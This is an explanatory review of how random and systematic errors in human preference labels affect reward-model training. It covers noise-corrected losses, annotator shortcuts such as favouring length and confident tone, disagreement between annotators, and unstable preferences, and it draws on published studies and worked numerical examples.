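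Muslimani and colleagues propose a loss that is less sensitive to random label errors. It is a symmetric loss, meaning that for any pair A and B, the loss if A wins and the loss if B wins add up to the same constant. They prove that the best reward function under their loss is the same with noisy labels as with clean ones, as long as each label has less than a one-half chance of being flipped. That chance can vary between pairs. The proof applies in the limit where the loss counts only whether each pair is in the right order, and it assumes that some available reward function orders every pair as its clean label does. The Bradley–Terry loss isn't symmetric and doesn't have this guarantee.

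The guarantee requires giving up information about the strength of preferences. In the example, a loss that counts only the order of labelled pairs would learn that A and B both beat C, but not whether A beats B, because only the strength of the preferences could show that. Muslimani and colleagues tested their method on a lunar lander, two simulated robots and a racing game, where it matched or outperformed the usual loss. They did not test it on language models.

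### Noise estimates for public datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives noise estimates for five public datasets. These include HH-RLHF, which contains Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data, and SHP, which comes from votes on Reddit.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Flagged labels | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
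| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1,702 of 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 1,013 of 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 5,957 of 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 125,334 of 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 169,809 of 355,456 | 47.77% |

The flags come from Cleanlab, an open-source library for finding mislabelled data. In outline, it trains a classifier and compares each label with a prediction made without seeing that label. For example, it flags a "bad" label if the classifier is at least as confident that the item is good as it usually is for items labelled "good".

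This method flags labels that disagree with a model. A flagged label may be wrong, but the model may also have been wrong about an unusual answer, or lacked information that the annotator used. Pan and colleagues report no human check of the flagged labels, so the percentages don't show how many are errors.

There is reason to doubt the two high figures, for HH-RLHF and SHP, because Pan and colleagues' method labels answers one at a time. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF all include ratings of individual answers, but HH-RLHF records only which of two answers won. Its 321,600 items are exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in its training set, which suggests that the researchers labelled every winner "good" and every loser "bad". A poor answer that beat a terrible one would then count as good, and a classifier without access to the terrible one would reasonably disagree. SHP also consists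 of comparisons. If the classifier can barely predict the labels, it will disagree with close to half of them, which is consistent with the 47.77% figure.

The estimate for HH-RLHF could still be roughly right. Anthropic's agreement figure implies a similar error rate, 37%, if the researchers were always correct. But it implies 24% if they weren't, so it can't show whether the estimate is right.

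The low figures don't prove that the data is clean either. A classifier trained on labels that share a consistent mistake will learn the mistake and won't flag it. Liu and colleagues also used preference models to estimate how people would split on each pair in datasets they call PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra, and found that most pairs were close calls. This is consistent with few flags, because Cleanlab flags labels that a model confidently rejects, and a model isn't confident about a close call.

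### Correcting the loss for noise

If a developer knows the flip rate, they can correct for it during training. Let L(w,l) be the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss when the label records w as the winner and l as the loser, and L(l,w) the loss if the label were the other way round. The corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)L(w,l) − εL(l,w)] / (1 − 2ε)

The first term trains the model on the recorded label. The second subtracts some of the loss for the opposite label, to undo the effect of flips elsewhere in the data. If a careful annotator would choose A, a fraction 1 − ε of labels record A and the rest record B. Averaging over both cancels the L(B,A) terms and leaves L(A,B) multiplied by (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε. Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives L(A,B), the loss a clean label would give. In the earlier example, where noise turned a 90% preference into 74% of labels, training with the corrected loss recovers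 the original gap of 2.20.

For the Bradley–Terry loss, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss minus ε/(1 − 2ε) times the score gap in favour of the recorded winner, which is a third of the gap at ε = 0.2. The ordinary loss approaches zero as the gap grows, but the corrected loss keeps falling. For a pair with a single label, widening the gap therefore always lowers the loss, even if the label is wrong. The correction cancels the effect of wrong labels only on average, across repeated labels or many similar pairs, so a model that can memorise individual pairs may do badly.

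The developer also needs to know the flip rate, ε. If 74% of labels favour A, assuming a flip rate of 16% gives a true preference of about 85%, and assuming 26% gives 100%. Both rates are consistent with annotators who agree 73% of the time. If the developer assumes a flip rate of 20% when the real rate is 10%, a true preference of 90% for A produces 82% of labels for A, which the formula converts into an impossible 103%. Training then pushes the scores apart without limit.

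A related method, forward correction, leaves the labels alone and adds noise to the prediction. The model calculates its usual probability P and converts it to ε + (1 − 2ε)P. The loss compares this result with the labels and can't fall below zero. Pan and colleagues tested the method against ordinary training after flipping 20% of the training labels in three datasets. The table gives R², the share of variation in the unaltered test labels that each model explained, and includes their own method, SelectiveRM.

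| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Forward correction | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Forward correction helped a little on all three. SelectiveRM helped more. It compares each label with the model's predictions for similar answers and discards the fraction that fits worst. It works best when that fraction is close to the real noise rate, so it still depends on a good estimate of ε. It also assumes that similar answers deserve similar scores, so it may discard a correct label on an answer with one subtle but fatal mistake. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern.

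The experiment is also easier than the real problem. The paper describes the added noise as having one flip rate for positive labels and one for negative labels, although its introduction argues that real noise varies with the item. The models scored single answers instead of learning from pairs, and training changed only a small network on top of a frozen language model. The results are encouraging for noise correction in general, but they don't measure how much the pairwise formula would help a full reward model.

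Some developers use the annotator's stated confidence instead of estimating a flip rate. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe a method that treats the strongest preference as a 95% chance that the chosen answer is better, and the weakest as 65%. The model is then trained toward a score gap of about 2.9 on the first pair and 0.6 on the second, so a low-confidence label can't create a large difference in score. Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose these percentages by intuition. In their alternative, the model learns from the data how large a gap corresponds to "slightly better" or "significantly better". This alternative matched or outperformed the hand-set methods on several benchmarks. Both approaches rely on the confidence annotators report, so they don't correct for a careless annotator who clicks "significantly better" on the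 wrong answer.

### Repeated labels and annotator monitoring

The most direct way to reduce random error is to have several people label each pair and take the majority answer. If each annotator errs independently on 16% of pairs, the majority of three is wrong on about 7%, and the majority of five on about 3%. On a hard pair where each person errs 40% of the time, the majority of three is still wrong 35% of the time, and the majority of five 32%. Extra labels therefore help less on hard pairs, where errors are most common. They also take money that could be spent on labeling new pairs, and a reward model can average out some noise by learning from many similar comparisons.

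Averaging many judgements greatly reduces the random error in overall preferences. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves. The two halves gave almost the same overall preferences, with a reliability of 0.97 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Random error therefore had little effect on the overall preferences, but individual labels may still have been unreliable, and both halves would contain any mistake that most annotators made.

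Labels can also be more consistent when people work with a language model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people working without AI tools matched earlier human labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective pairs. A language model guided by human-checked examples matched them on 93% and 84%.

A developer may prefer to find careless annotators and retrain or replace them. The usual method is to have an expert relabel a sample of each annotator's work. Liu and colleagues show why this is inefficient for preferences. Suppose a careful annotator and an expert would each choose A 60% of the time on a close pair. They will agree only 52% of the time, while an annotator who tosses a coin will agree with the expert 50% of the time. On a clear pair, where each would choose A 95% of the time, a careful annotator agrees with the expert about 90% of the time. In three of the four datasets that Liu and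 colleagues examined, most pairs were close, and an expert would need to check 100 to 500 labels to judge one annotator reliably, out of the 1,000 or so that the annotator might produce in a week.

Liu and colleagues recommend showing annotators some pairs twice, without telling them, and measuring how often they repeat their choice. This method needs no expert, so differences in taste between annotator and expert don't affect the result. In their model, a careful annotator almost always repeats a choice, so inconsistency is a sign of carelessness. They also show that developers can use the results to set pay, and that with enough repeated pairs, pay that rises steadily with consistency works better than a single bonus for passing a threshold.

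The method depends on careful people being consistent, and the 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* casts some doubt on that. Under Liu and colleagues' model, that rate would mean participants were effectively guessing on 64% of pairs, even though they were judging answers to their own questions. The true figure is probably lower, because the scale allowed ties and a change from a preference to a tie counted as inconsistent. Still, a developer who expected near-perfect consistency would have classed many of these people as careless. Repeated pairs also can't identify annotators who make the same mistake every time, such as those who always pick the longer answer without reading either one.

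## Shortcuts that annotators share

Averaging preference labels does not remove errors that many annotators share. If people tend to mistake confidence for accuracy, most will prefer a confident wrong answer, however many labels the developer collects. Such systematic annotator error often comes from an annotator heuristic, a shortcut in which people judge an answer by a cue, such as its length or confidence, instead of the quality they are meant to assess.

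### Why annotators rely on cues

An annotator can see at a glance which of two answers is longer or sounds more confident, but may have to look up several facts to find out which is more accurate. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, paid crowdworkers 30 pence to score the overall quality of two answers, and 60 pence to check two answers for errors. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than a minute and a half on the quality scores. The error checkers typically spent less than three minutes on two answers, although they were told to check for several kinds of error and to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The checkers agreed closely with each other on whether an answer refused the request (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and much less on whether it contained a factual mistake (0.64).

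Annotators who don't know the subject have even more reason to use a cue such as length, and doing so can be sensible. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, and an annotator who reads carefully but lacks expertise picks the better answer 65% of the time. Always picking the longer answer would be faster and more accurate. But the annotator would then be wrong on all of the 30% of pairs where the shorter answer is better, and so would everyone else who used the shortcut.

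### Why majority votes don't remove shared errors

Suppose five people label a pair of answers and the majority decides. If each person is independently wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong 16% of the time. Now suppose the worse answer has a misleading cue that makes each person wrong 60% of the time. The majority is then wrong 68% of the time, so the vote does worse than a single annotator.

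| Annotators per pair | Majority wrong if each errs 30% of the time | Majority wrong if each errs 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 22% | 65% |
| 5 | 16% | 68% |
| 25 | 2% | 85% |

The annotators in the last column share errors only because the same feature of the pair pushes them all towards the same answer, not because they confer or copy each other. Adding more annotators gives a better estimate of what most annotators would choose, which in this case is the worse answer.

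Real datasets contain pairs with and without misleading cues. Suppose a cue misleads annotators on a fifth of the pairs, and they are wrong 60% of the time on those pairs and 15% of the time on the rest. With one annotator per pair, 24% of labels are wrong. With five, the majority is wrong on 16% of pairs, and most of those errors are on pairs with the cue. With 25, the error rate rises to 17%, and it approaches 20% as the number of annotators grows.

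The same thing happens when a reward model averages the labels. If 60% of them favour the worse answer, the model learns to give that answer the higher score.

### Confidence and missed mistakes

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They gave five language models articles to summarise, products to describe and how-to questions to answer. Using hidden instructions, they told the models to write either authoritatively and persuasively, as if they knew the subject very well, or cautiously and uncertainly, as if it were unfamiliar. In two other versions, they asked for technical language or for short words suitable for a child. Including those written without any such instruction, the models produced 1,500 answers.

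Three separate groups of crowdworkers judged the answers. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and the third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers marked errors in 300 of the answers themselves. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the researchers left refusals out of the main results. In the table, an inconsistent answer is one that misrepresents information from the prompt.

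| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Among cautious, ordinary and assertive answers, crowdworkers thought the assertive ones were the most accurate, but the researchers found they were the least accurate. Crowdworkers marked factual errors at over half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, about a fifth in ordinary answers, and less than a tenth in assertive ones.

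Complex language didn't mislead crowdworkers about facts the way assertive language did. They reported factual errors at about the same rate in simple and complex answers, although the researchers found fewer in the complex ones. But crowdworkers underestimated repetition in both complex and assertive answers. They marked 1.2% of assertive answers as repetitive, while the researchers marked 10.5%.

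The researchers checked only about 60 answers of each type. The factual error rates they found, 12.5% for cautious answers and 24.6% for assertive ones, correspond to about 6 and 14 answers, so the difference could be chance. On assertive answers, the gap between the crowdworkers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% is too large to dismiss as chance. The researchers also knew the hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their marks aren't strictly unbiased. They noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. This may explain why the researchers found fewer errors in cautious answers, but not why crowdworkers found more.

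Overall quality scores correlated with ratings of assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Hosking and colleagues point out that the cause could run either way, since people may describe an answer as assertive because they think it is good. In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, they estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors and inconsistencies had much smaller effects. People therefore gave mistakes little weight when they judged quality. They also missed most mistakes when asked to look for them. The study is indirect evidence about preference labels, because annotators scored each answer individually, though they saw two side by side.

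### Length and formatting

Research on answer length has produced conflicting findings. In Hosking and colleagues' data, quality scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. Frick and colleagues found that choosing the longer answer matched about 60% of Chatbot Arena votes on hard prompts. But the answers in each vote came from two different language models, so if the better model also wrote more, people could have been voting for its other qualities.

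*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found no preference for length. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared answers to a wide range of instructions, all written by a small model, Alpaca-7B. Preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. Separate ratings of individual answers didn't rise with length either. Answers rated 3 out of 7 averaged 49.7 words, and those rated 7 averaged 48.3. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* examines, chosen answers were only slightly longer, averaging 956 characters compared with 940 for rejected ones.

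Bansal and colleagues warn that, despite their result, people may still have a general preference for longer answers. They limited each answer to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), which left little room for padding or extra detail. Averages can also hide opposite preferences on different prompts, if people want more detail in an explanation and less in an email. The result does show that length isn't a universal cue, so developers can't assume a new dataset has a length preference without checking.

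There is less direct evidence on formatting. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a way to collect it by rewriting an answer to change one feature, such as its use of lists or jargon, and asking several people which version they prefer. In one example, most people preferred an answer with specific technical details to a vague one that listed broad headings. So people don't always prefer a list, at least when they know the subject. The researchers had recruited people with specialist knowledge to judge the vague answers, because ordinary crowdworkers might not have noticed what was missing.

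### When a cue counts as an error

Annotators aren't necessarily making a mistake when the answers they prefer are longer than the ones they reject. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that detailed answers are naturally longer, that people often rate thorough explanations above brief ones, and that users sometimes ask for long answers.

A simple model shows what would. Suppose the log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B are

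a × (quality of A − quality of B) + b × (length of A − length of B)

The coefficient a measures how strongly annotators respond to quality, and b measures how strongly they respond to length itself. In ordinary data, better answers are often longer, so both terms often favour the same answer, and even annotators with b = 0 would choose longer answers more often. To find b, a researcher has to compare answers of equal quality but different length, which removes the quality term. If annotators then choose the longer answer 60% of the time, length alone has shifted their choices.

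*Judging the Judges* (2026) applies this idea to language models that act as judges, and the design would also work for people. Some pairs contain an original answer and a copy padded with filler, which is longer but no better. Others contain a complete answer and a copy with content removed. A judge who cares only about length and one who cares only about quality will both prefer the complete answer to the shortened copy, so only the padded pairs can distinguish them. In those pairs, the first judge will choose the padded copy, while the second will choose the original or call a tie.

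When researchers can't hold quality fixed, they can measure it separately, as Hosking and colleagues did. Telling the models to sound assertive may have changed how many mistakes the models made, so the researchers couldn't treat every change in the crowdworkers' judgements as bias. They compared those judgements with their own and checked whether the gap changed with the tone.

Both approaches require a definition of quality that excludes the cue. If a user asks for a 50-word summary, length is part of the task. If developers want answers that express the right amount of doubt, tone matters too, and caution makes an answer worse when the question has a well-established answer. Relying on the cue is an error only to the extent that annotators give it more or less weight than it has in the intended target.

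### The length test with lawyers

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied answer length with practising lawyers. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write answers to 30 realistic legal tasks, such as drafting a summary for a client, at three quality levels. They instructed the model to show excellent, good or intermediate depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance. The lawyers then compared answers from different levels without knowing which level each came from.

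The lawyers chose the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time. That answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so they clearly weren't always picking the longer answer. They chose the higher level at about the same rate whether the difference in length was small or large, with 64.0% in the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest.

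For a follow-up, Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent answer and had the model write the lower-quality one again, making it longer than the excellent one by as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the good one 700, the new good answer would have about 1,300. Twelve lawyers from the original study then judged 300 of the new pairs, having already judged the original versions.

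| Comparison | Judgements | Chose excellent when it was longer | Chose excellent when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent or intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent or good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

To estimate how much of the original preference was linked to length, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter later hurt it. Let L be the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else, in percentage points. Then

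50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. The original advantage over chance was 20.3 points, and length accounts for 13.3 of them, or about 66%. With only 12 lawyers the uncertainty is large: the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

The experiment shows that expert choices depend heavily on something that comes with length, but it reversed the lengths without holding quality fixed, so the 66% isn't necessarily a length bias. A longer draft may cover points that the short one missed, in which case some of the lawyers were right to change their minds. Yang and colleagues warn that rewriting may have altered quality in other ways too, and that length and quality may be naturally linked in legal work, where a better analysis considers more exceptions. Padding the answers with filler would help show whether the lawyers were responding to something useful.

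### Order and context

Annotators may also use an answer's position as a cue, but developers can deal with this more easily. If they randomise which answer comes first, a habit of choosing the first one helps the better answer as often as the worse one, so the shared error becomes label noise. Randomising the order doesn't help with length and tone, because they are part of the answers.

An annotator's general impression of an answer can also affect judgements that should be separate from it. Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced one of the two answers with one the same model had written to a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated the swapped answer lower over 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither property depends on the prompt and the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.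 The researchers suspect that people quickly judge the whole answer and then expect a bad one to contain errors.

Annotators' preferences also depend on how the question is asked. Bansal and colleagues had one group of workers rate answers individually and another group compare them in pairs. The ratings and comparisons gave different results for about 59% of 500 pairs. In most of these, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The two methods produced opposite winners on 14% of pairs, or about a third of those where neither gave a tie. In one case, workers who compared the answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them separately marked the dense answer down for being dense.

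Researchers have begun to record how annotators read before they choose. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes data on the order in which people read the prompt and the two answers, with estimates of which words they looked at. In one example, the prompt asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties. The annotator focused on a strange remark about mayonnaise being a weapon and chose the answer that contained it. One example doesn't establish a pattern, but developers could use such records to find cases where people choose without reading both answers.

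### Strain as a possible source of shared error

Annotators who work under the same conditions might make similar errors even without a misleading cue in the answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that long exposure to distressing material could shift what annotators prefer. Under sustained strain, they suggest, people may favour replies that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation over replies that soon turn to practical help. The evidence of strain comes mainly from people who moderate content or label harmful material, and the paper has no direct evidence that strain has affected preference labels.

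Strain could make some annotators favor validating replies, and this bias could remain after labels are averaged. If a fraction f of labels come from annotators under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing the validating reply by δ, the overall preference for that reply rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a 50% preference becomes 53%, and the reward model learns a reward about 0.12 higher for that reply. The values of f and δ are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

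The shift would remain even if every annotator judged independently. Shared conditions would also make judgements correlated, so each new label would provide less information. By one calculation, labels from 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would provide about as much information as labels from 48 independent people. The correlation would make the shift harder to measure, but not larger.

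The hypothesis leads to five predictions:

- An annotator's preference for unconditional validation should grow with exposure to distressing material.
- Trained models should show the effect most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
- Models whose annotators worked under different conditions should differ most on those same emotional prompts.
- Affected models should spend more of a reply on validation, relative to advice or referral.
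- On prompts where a model might either refuse or offer support, such as mentions of suicidal thoughts, affected models should refuse less often.

Only the first prediction concerns annotators directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The others concern finished models, which could show the same pattern because a company wanted a warmer product. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan a pilot study on three versions of one public model to check whether they can measure the style reliably, but they say the study can't identify the cause. Their hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable over time once researchers accounted for changes in topics, models and instructions.

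### More time and more expertise

Giving annotators more time should reduce the need for shortcuts, but only if they use it. Yang and colleagues allowed the lawyers up to 20 minutes for each judgement, but the median comparison took 1.9 minutes. Each lawyer made three comparisons among the same three answers, which would take about six minutes at that pace. The reported differences in length suggest that the three answers totalled several thousand words, so many lawyers probably skimmed them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lawyers may have been quick partly because they relied on cues such as length. A developer who pays for more time may therefore also need to check that annotators use it to read.

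Expertise helps when it lets someone detect the error. Hosking and colleagues found nearly five times as many factual errors in ordinary answers as the crowdworkers did, but they also worked more carefully, so their skill may not account for all of the difference. The lawyers' preferences reversed when the lengths did, despite their expertise. If the longer drafts really were worse, a majority vote wouldn't have helped either. With each lawyer choosing the lower-quality answer 56.3% of the time, a majority of five would choose it about 62% of the time.

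Experts are also expensive. Yang and colleagues valued the lawyers' time at $125 to $1,000 an hour, or about $16 a judgement, though much of the work was unpaid.

A language model can also write a critique of each answer for the annotator. If the critique points to the sentence that contains a mistake, the annotator can check that sentence in much less time than it takes to search the whole answer, and so has less reason to take a shortcut. But a critique that is wrong and written in a confident tone could lead the annotator to misjudge the answer. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Si and colleagues in which people relied too heavily on convincing but incorrect explanations from language models.

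### Checklists and rubrics

Annotators may give more weight to the mistakes they notice if they have to look for mistakes before scoring an answer. Some of Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers checked each answer for a list of errors before they scored its overall quality. For nearly every type of error, their overall scores followed the errors they had marked more closely than did the scores of people who never saw the list. Checking first doesn't help with mistakes that annotators miss, and these crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors.

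A rubric goes further, replacing the overall judgement with points for specific criteria. Yang and colleagues had the lawyers score some answers with rubrics that legal experts had written for each task. The rubrics did worse than comparisons at recovering the intended quality levels:

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality answer preferred or scored higher | 66.9% | 54.2% |
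| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling annotators | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

On about three quarters of the criteria, answers from different quality levels received the same points, so the criteria apparently didn't cover much of what distinguished the levels. Pooling more annotators can't correct errors that come from the rubric, because all the annotators use the same one. Their pooled scores converge on the order the rubric produces, whether or not it is the intended one.

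But the comparison is less favourable to preference labels than it looks, because the intended order was also the order of length. If only the 34% of the advantage that isn't associated with length reflects quality, the comparisons' 66.9% would fall to about 56%, barely above the rubrics' 54.2%. This estimate is rough because the 34% is very uncertain and comes from a subset of pairs, and length may have affected the rubric scores too. Yang and colleagues tested only one set of rubrics, and others might do better. Rubrics also record why one answer beat another, so a developer can discover that annotators are ignoring a criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest using a rubric to guide a comparison rather than to produce a score, which would work like the error list in Hosking and colleagues' study.

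### Replacing people with AI labellers

Language models used as annotators also have biases, though they don't get tired or rush to earn more. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, choose between two answers, then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. Its choice changed in 47% of comparisons. They recorded these as ties, which removes the position effect but leaves nearly half the pairs without a winner.

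Length preferences vary between models. In *Judging the Judges*, Claude showed a slight preference against padded answers (−0.12, where zero means no preference) and chose the complete answer over the shortened one 96% of the time, which is close to how a judge of quality should behave. *Penalizing Length* (2025) tested models on 1,851 pairs of translations that differed in length but were closely matched in quality. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, chose the shorter translation about half the time, while Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash chose it only 41% to 42% of the time. Quality was matched using automatic scores, so any length bias in those scores could affect the result. A developer can run tests like these on thousands of pairs before choosing a labeller, which would be slow and costly with people.

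Developers can also use a small number of human labels to correct a large number of AI ones. If people and a model label the same 500 pairs, the differences show how the model's labels are biased, and training can adjust for this on thousands of pairs that only the model has labelled. The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on 500 pairs. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding more AI labels can't remove that uncertainty if the method is designed to remove all the bias.

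Their method accepts some bias in return for less random variation. With unlimited AI labels, the best weight for the correction based on human labels is

B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the AI's bias as it affects training, n is the number of human labels, and S is the variation in the human signal that the AI's labels can't predict. If S = 1 and n = 100, a bias of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.5 and a bias of 0.3 gives 0.9. The developer doesn't know B or S in practice, so the method estimates the weights during training. It outperformed earlier methods in Frankel and colleagues' experiments, the largest of which used a model with 3 billion parameters.

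The method treats the human labels as correct, so it can remove an AI's preference for long answers only if the human annotators don't share it. If they do, the correction will keep that preference or even add it to an AI that didn't have it. The choice of annotators for the small set therefore matters a great deal. A developer who needs only a few hundred human labels may be able to afford experts who check every fact, which would be too expensive for the whole dataset.

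## Disagreement, and answers with no preference behind them

Often neither answer in a pair is the right choice, so the label can't be called an error, random or shared. Two careful annotators may want different things from a chatbot or understand the question differently, and some annotators choose only because the task requires a choice. A preference label records which answer the annotator chose but not why, so a reward model learns from all of these labels in the same way.

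### Four reasons for a split

Suppose a user writes, "I'm leaving university to start a business. What should I do first?" Answer A gives a detailed plan and a blunt list of risks. Answer B is warm and encouraging, and suggests one small step. The instructions ask which answer is more helpful, and annotators split evenly.

Some of these annotators may have made a mistake because they skimmed the plan and missed a serious legal error. They would choose B if they read it again. Others may disagree about values. One may think a chatbot should be frank about risks, while another thinks it should respect the user's decision and not discourage them. A third group may differ over whether "helpful" means informative or supportive. The rest may have no settled preference. They have never thought about how a chatbot should handle such a request, so they pick the answer with the better opening line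 and might pick the other one tomorrow.

| Reason for the split | If the same person chooses again | If the instructions become clearer |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistake | The choice may change, and careful reading corrects it | Little effect |
| Different values | Same choice | People still disagree |
| Different readings | Same choice | The disagreement shrinks |
| No settled preference | The choice may change with wording, order or mood | The choice may stay unstable |

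Showing annotators the same pair of responses twice doesn't reveal whether they disagree because they have different values or because they interpret words like "helpful" differently. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean supportive will make the same choice both times.

### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people labelled each pair of answers. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 with three to five. The researchers called a pair diverging if annotators favoured different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

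The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes per pair. These were the five most common causes in HelpSteer2:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |

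One unclear request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server". PostgreSQL is a database program. One answer described the server's strengths, while the other showed a command prompt ready for input. Each answer fits a reasonable reading of the request.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotation errors. Their evidence counts against treating every minority vote as noise, but it doesn't show that the annotators had stable tastes, because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the pairs of answers. In one pair, about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. Some annotators may have wanted detail and others brevity, but people with no view on length could have split the same way. Researchers would have to ask the same annotators again to tell which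 explanation is right.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Survey researchers encountered this problem long before chatbots. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, studied Americans who had answered the same political questions several times over four years. Many changed sides between interviews, but the changes nearly cancelled out, so overall opinion barely moved. Answers given four years apart matched about as well as answers given two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer interval should have produced more changes.

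Converse showed that an extreme model could fit such data. In the model, some people have a fixed opinion, while everyone else picks a side at random each time. If 20% of people switch sides between two interviews, the model implies that 40% are guessing, because half the guessers pick the same side twice by luck. Researchers call answers with no opinion behind them non-attitudes. Later political scientists have disputed how many citizens lack real opinions, but few would say that every survey answer expresses a real opinion.

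Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this work to preference labels in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They explain that people often answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and that adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically. Many annotation tasks have no such option.

Ghafouri and colleagues also draw on research into constructed preferences, which people form while answering rather than recall from memory. Lichtenstein and Slovic described a well-known sign of this in 1971: people may choose one option over another, yet value the other more highly when they rate each separately. For example, someone might choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, then name a higher price for the large one. In 1995, Slovic argued that people build preferences from whatever seems relevant at the time, rather than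 consulting a complete ranking of options in their heads. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference therefore contains some information about what a person cares about.

### One person's scores for the same answer

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers on a scale up to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rate how harmful a user's request is from 0 to 100. They used a language model to find cases where the same person had rated items with nearly the same meaning. They called two such ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts in a single person's scores.

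| Dataset | Candidate pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median annotator's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

These rates are only rough. The paper gives a mean difference of 23.7 points across all 683 PRISM pairs. If only a fifth of the pairs differed by 15 points or more, that fifth would have to differ by nearly 60 points on average, which seems too high. For PluriHarms, the 673 ratings cover only seven pairs of requests, and in four of those the researchers judged one request to be more harmful than the other, so some difference in scores was reasonable. On the other three pairs, which differed only in wording, 29.2% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to the same request in different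 technical terms.

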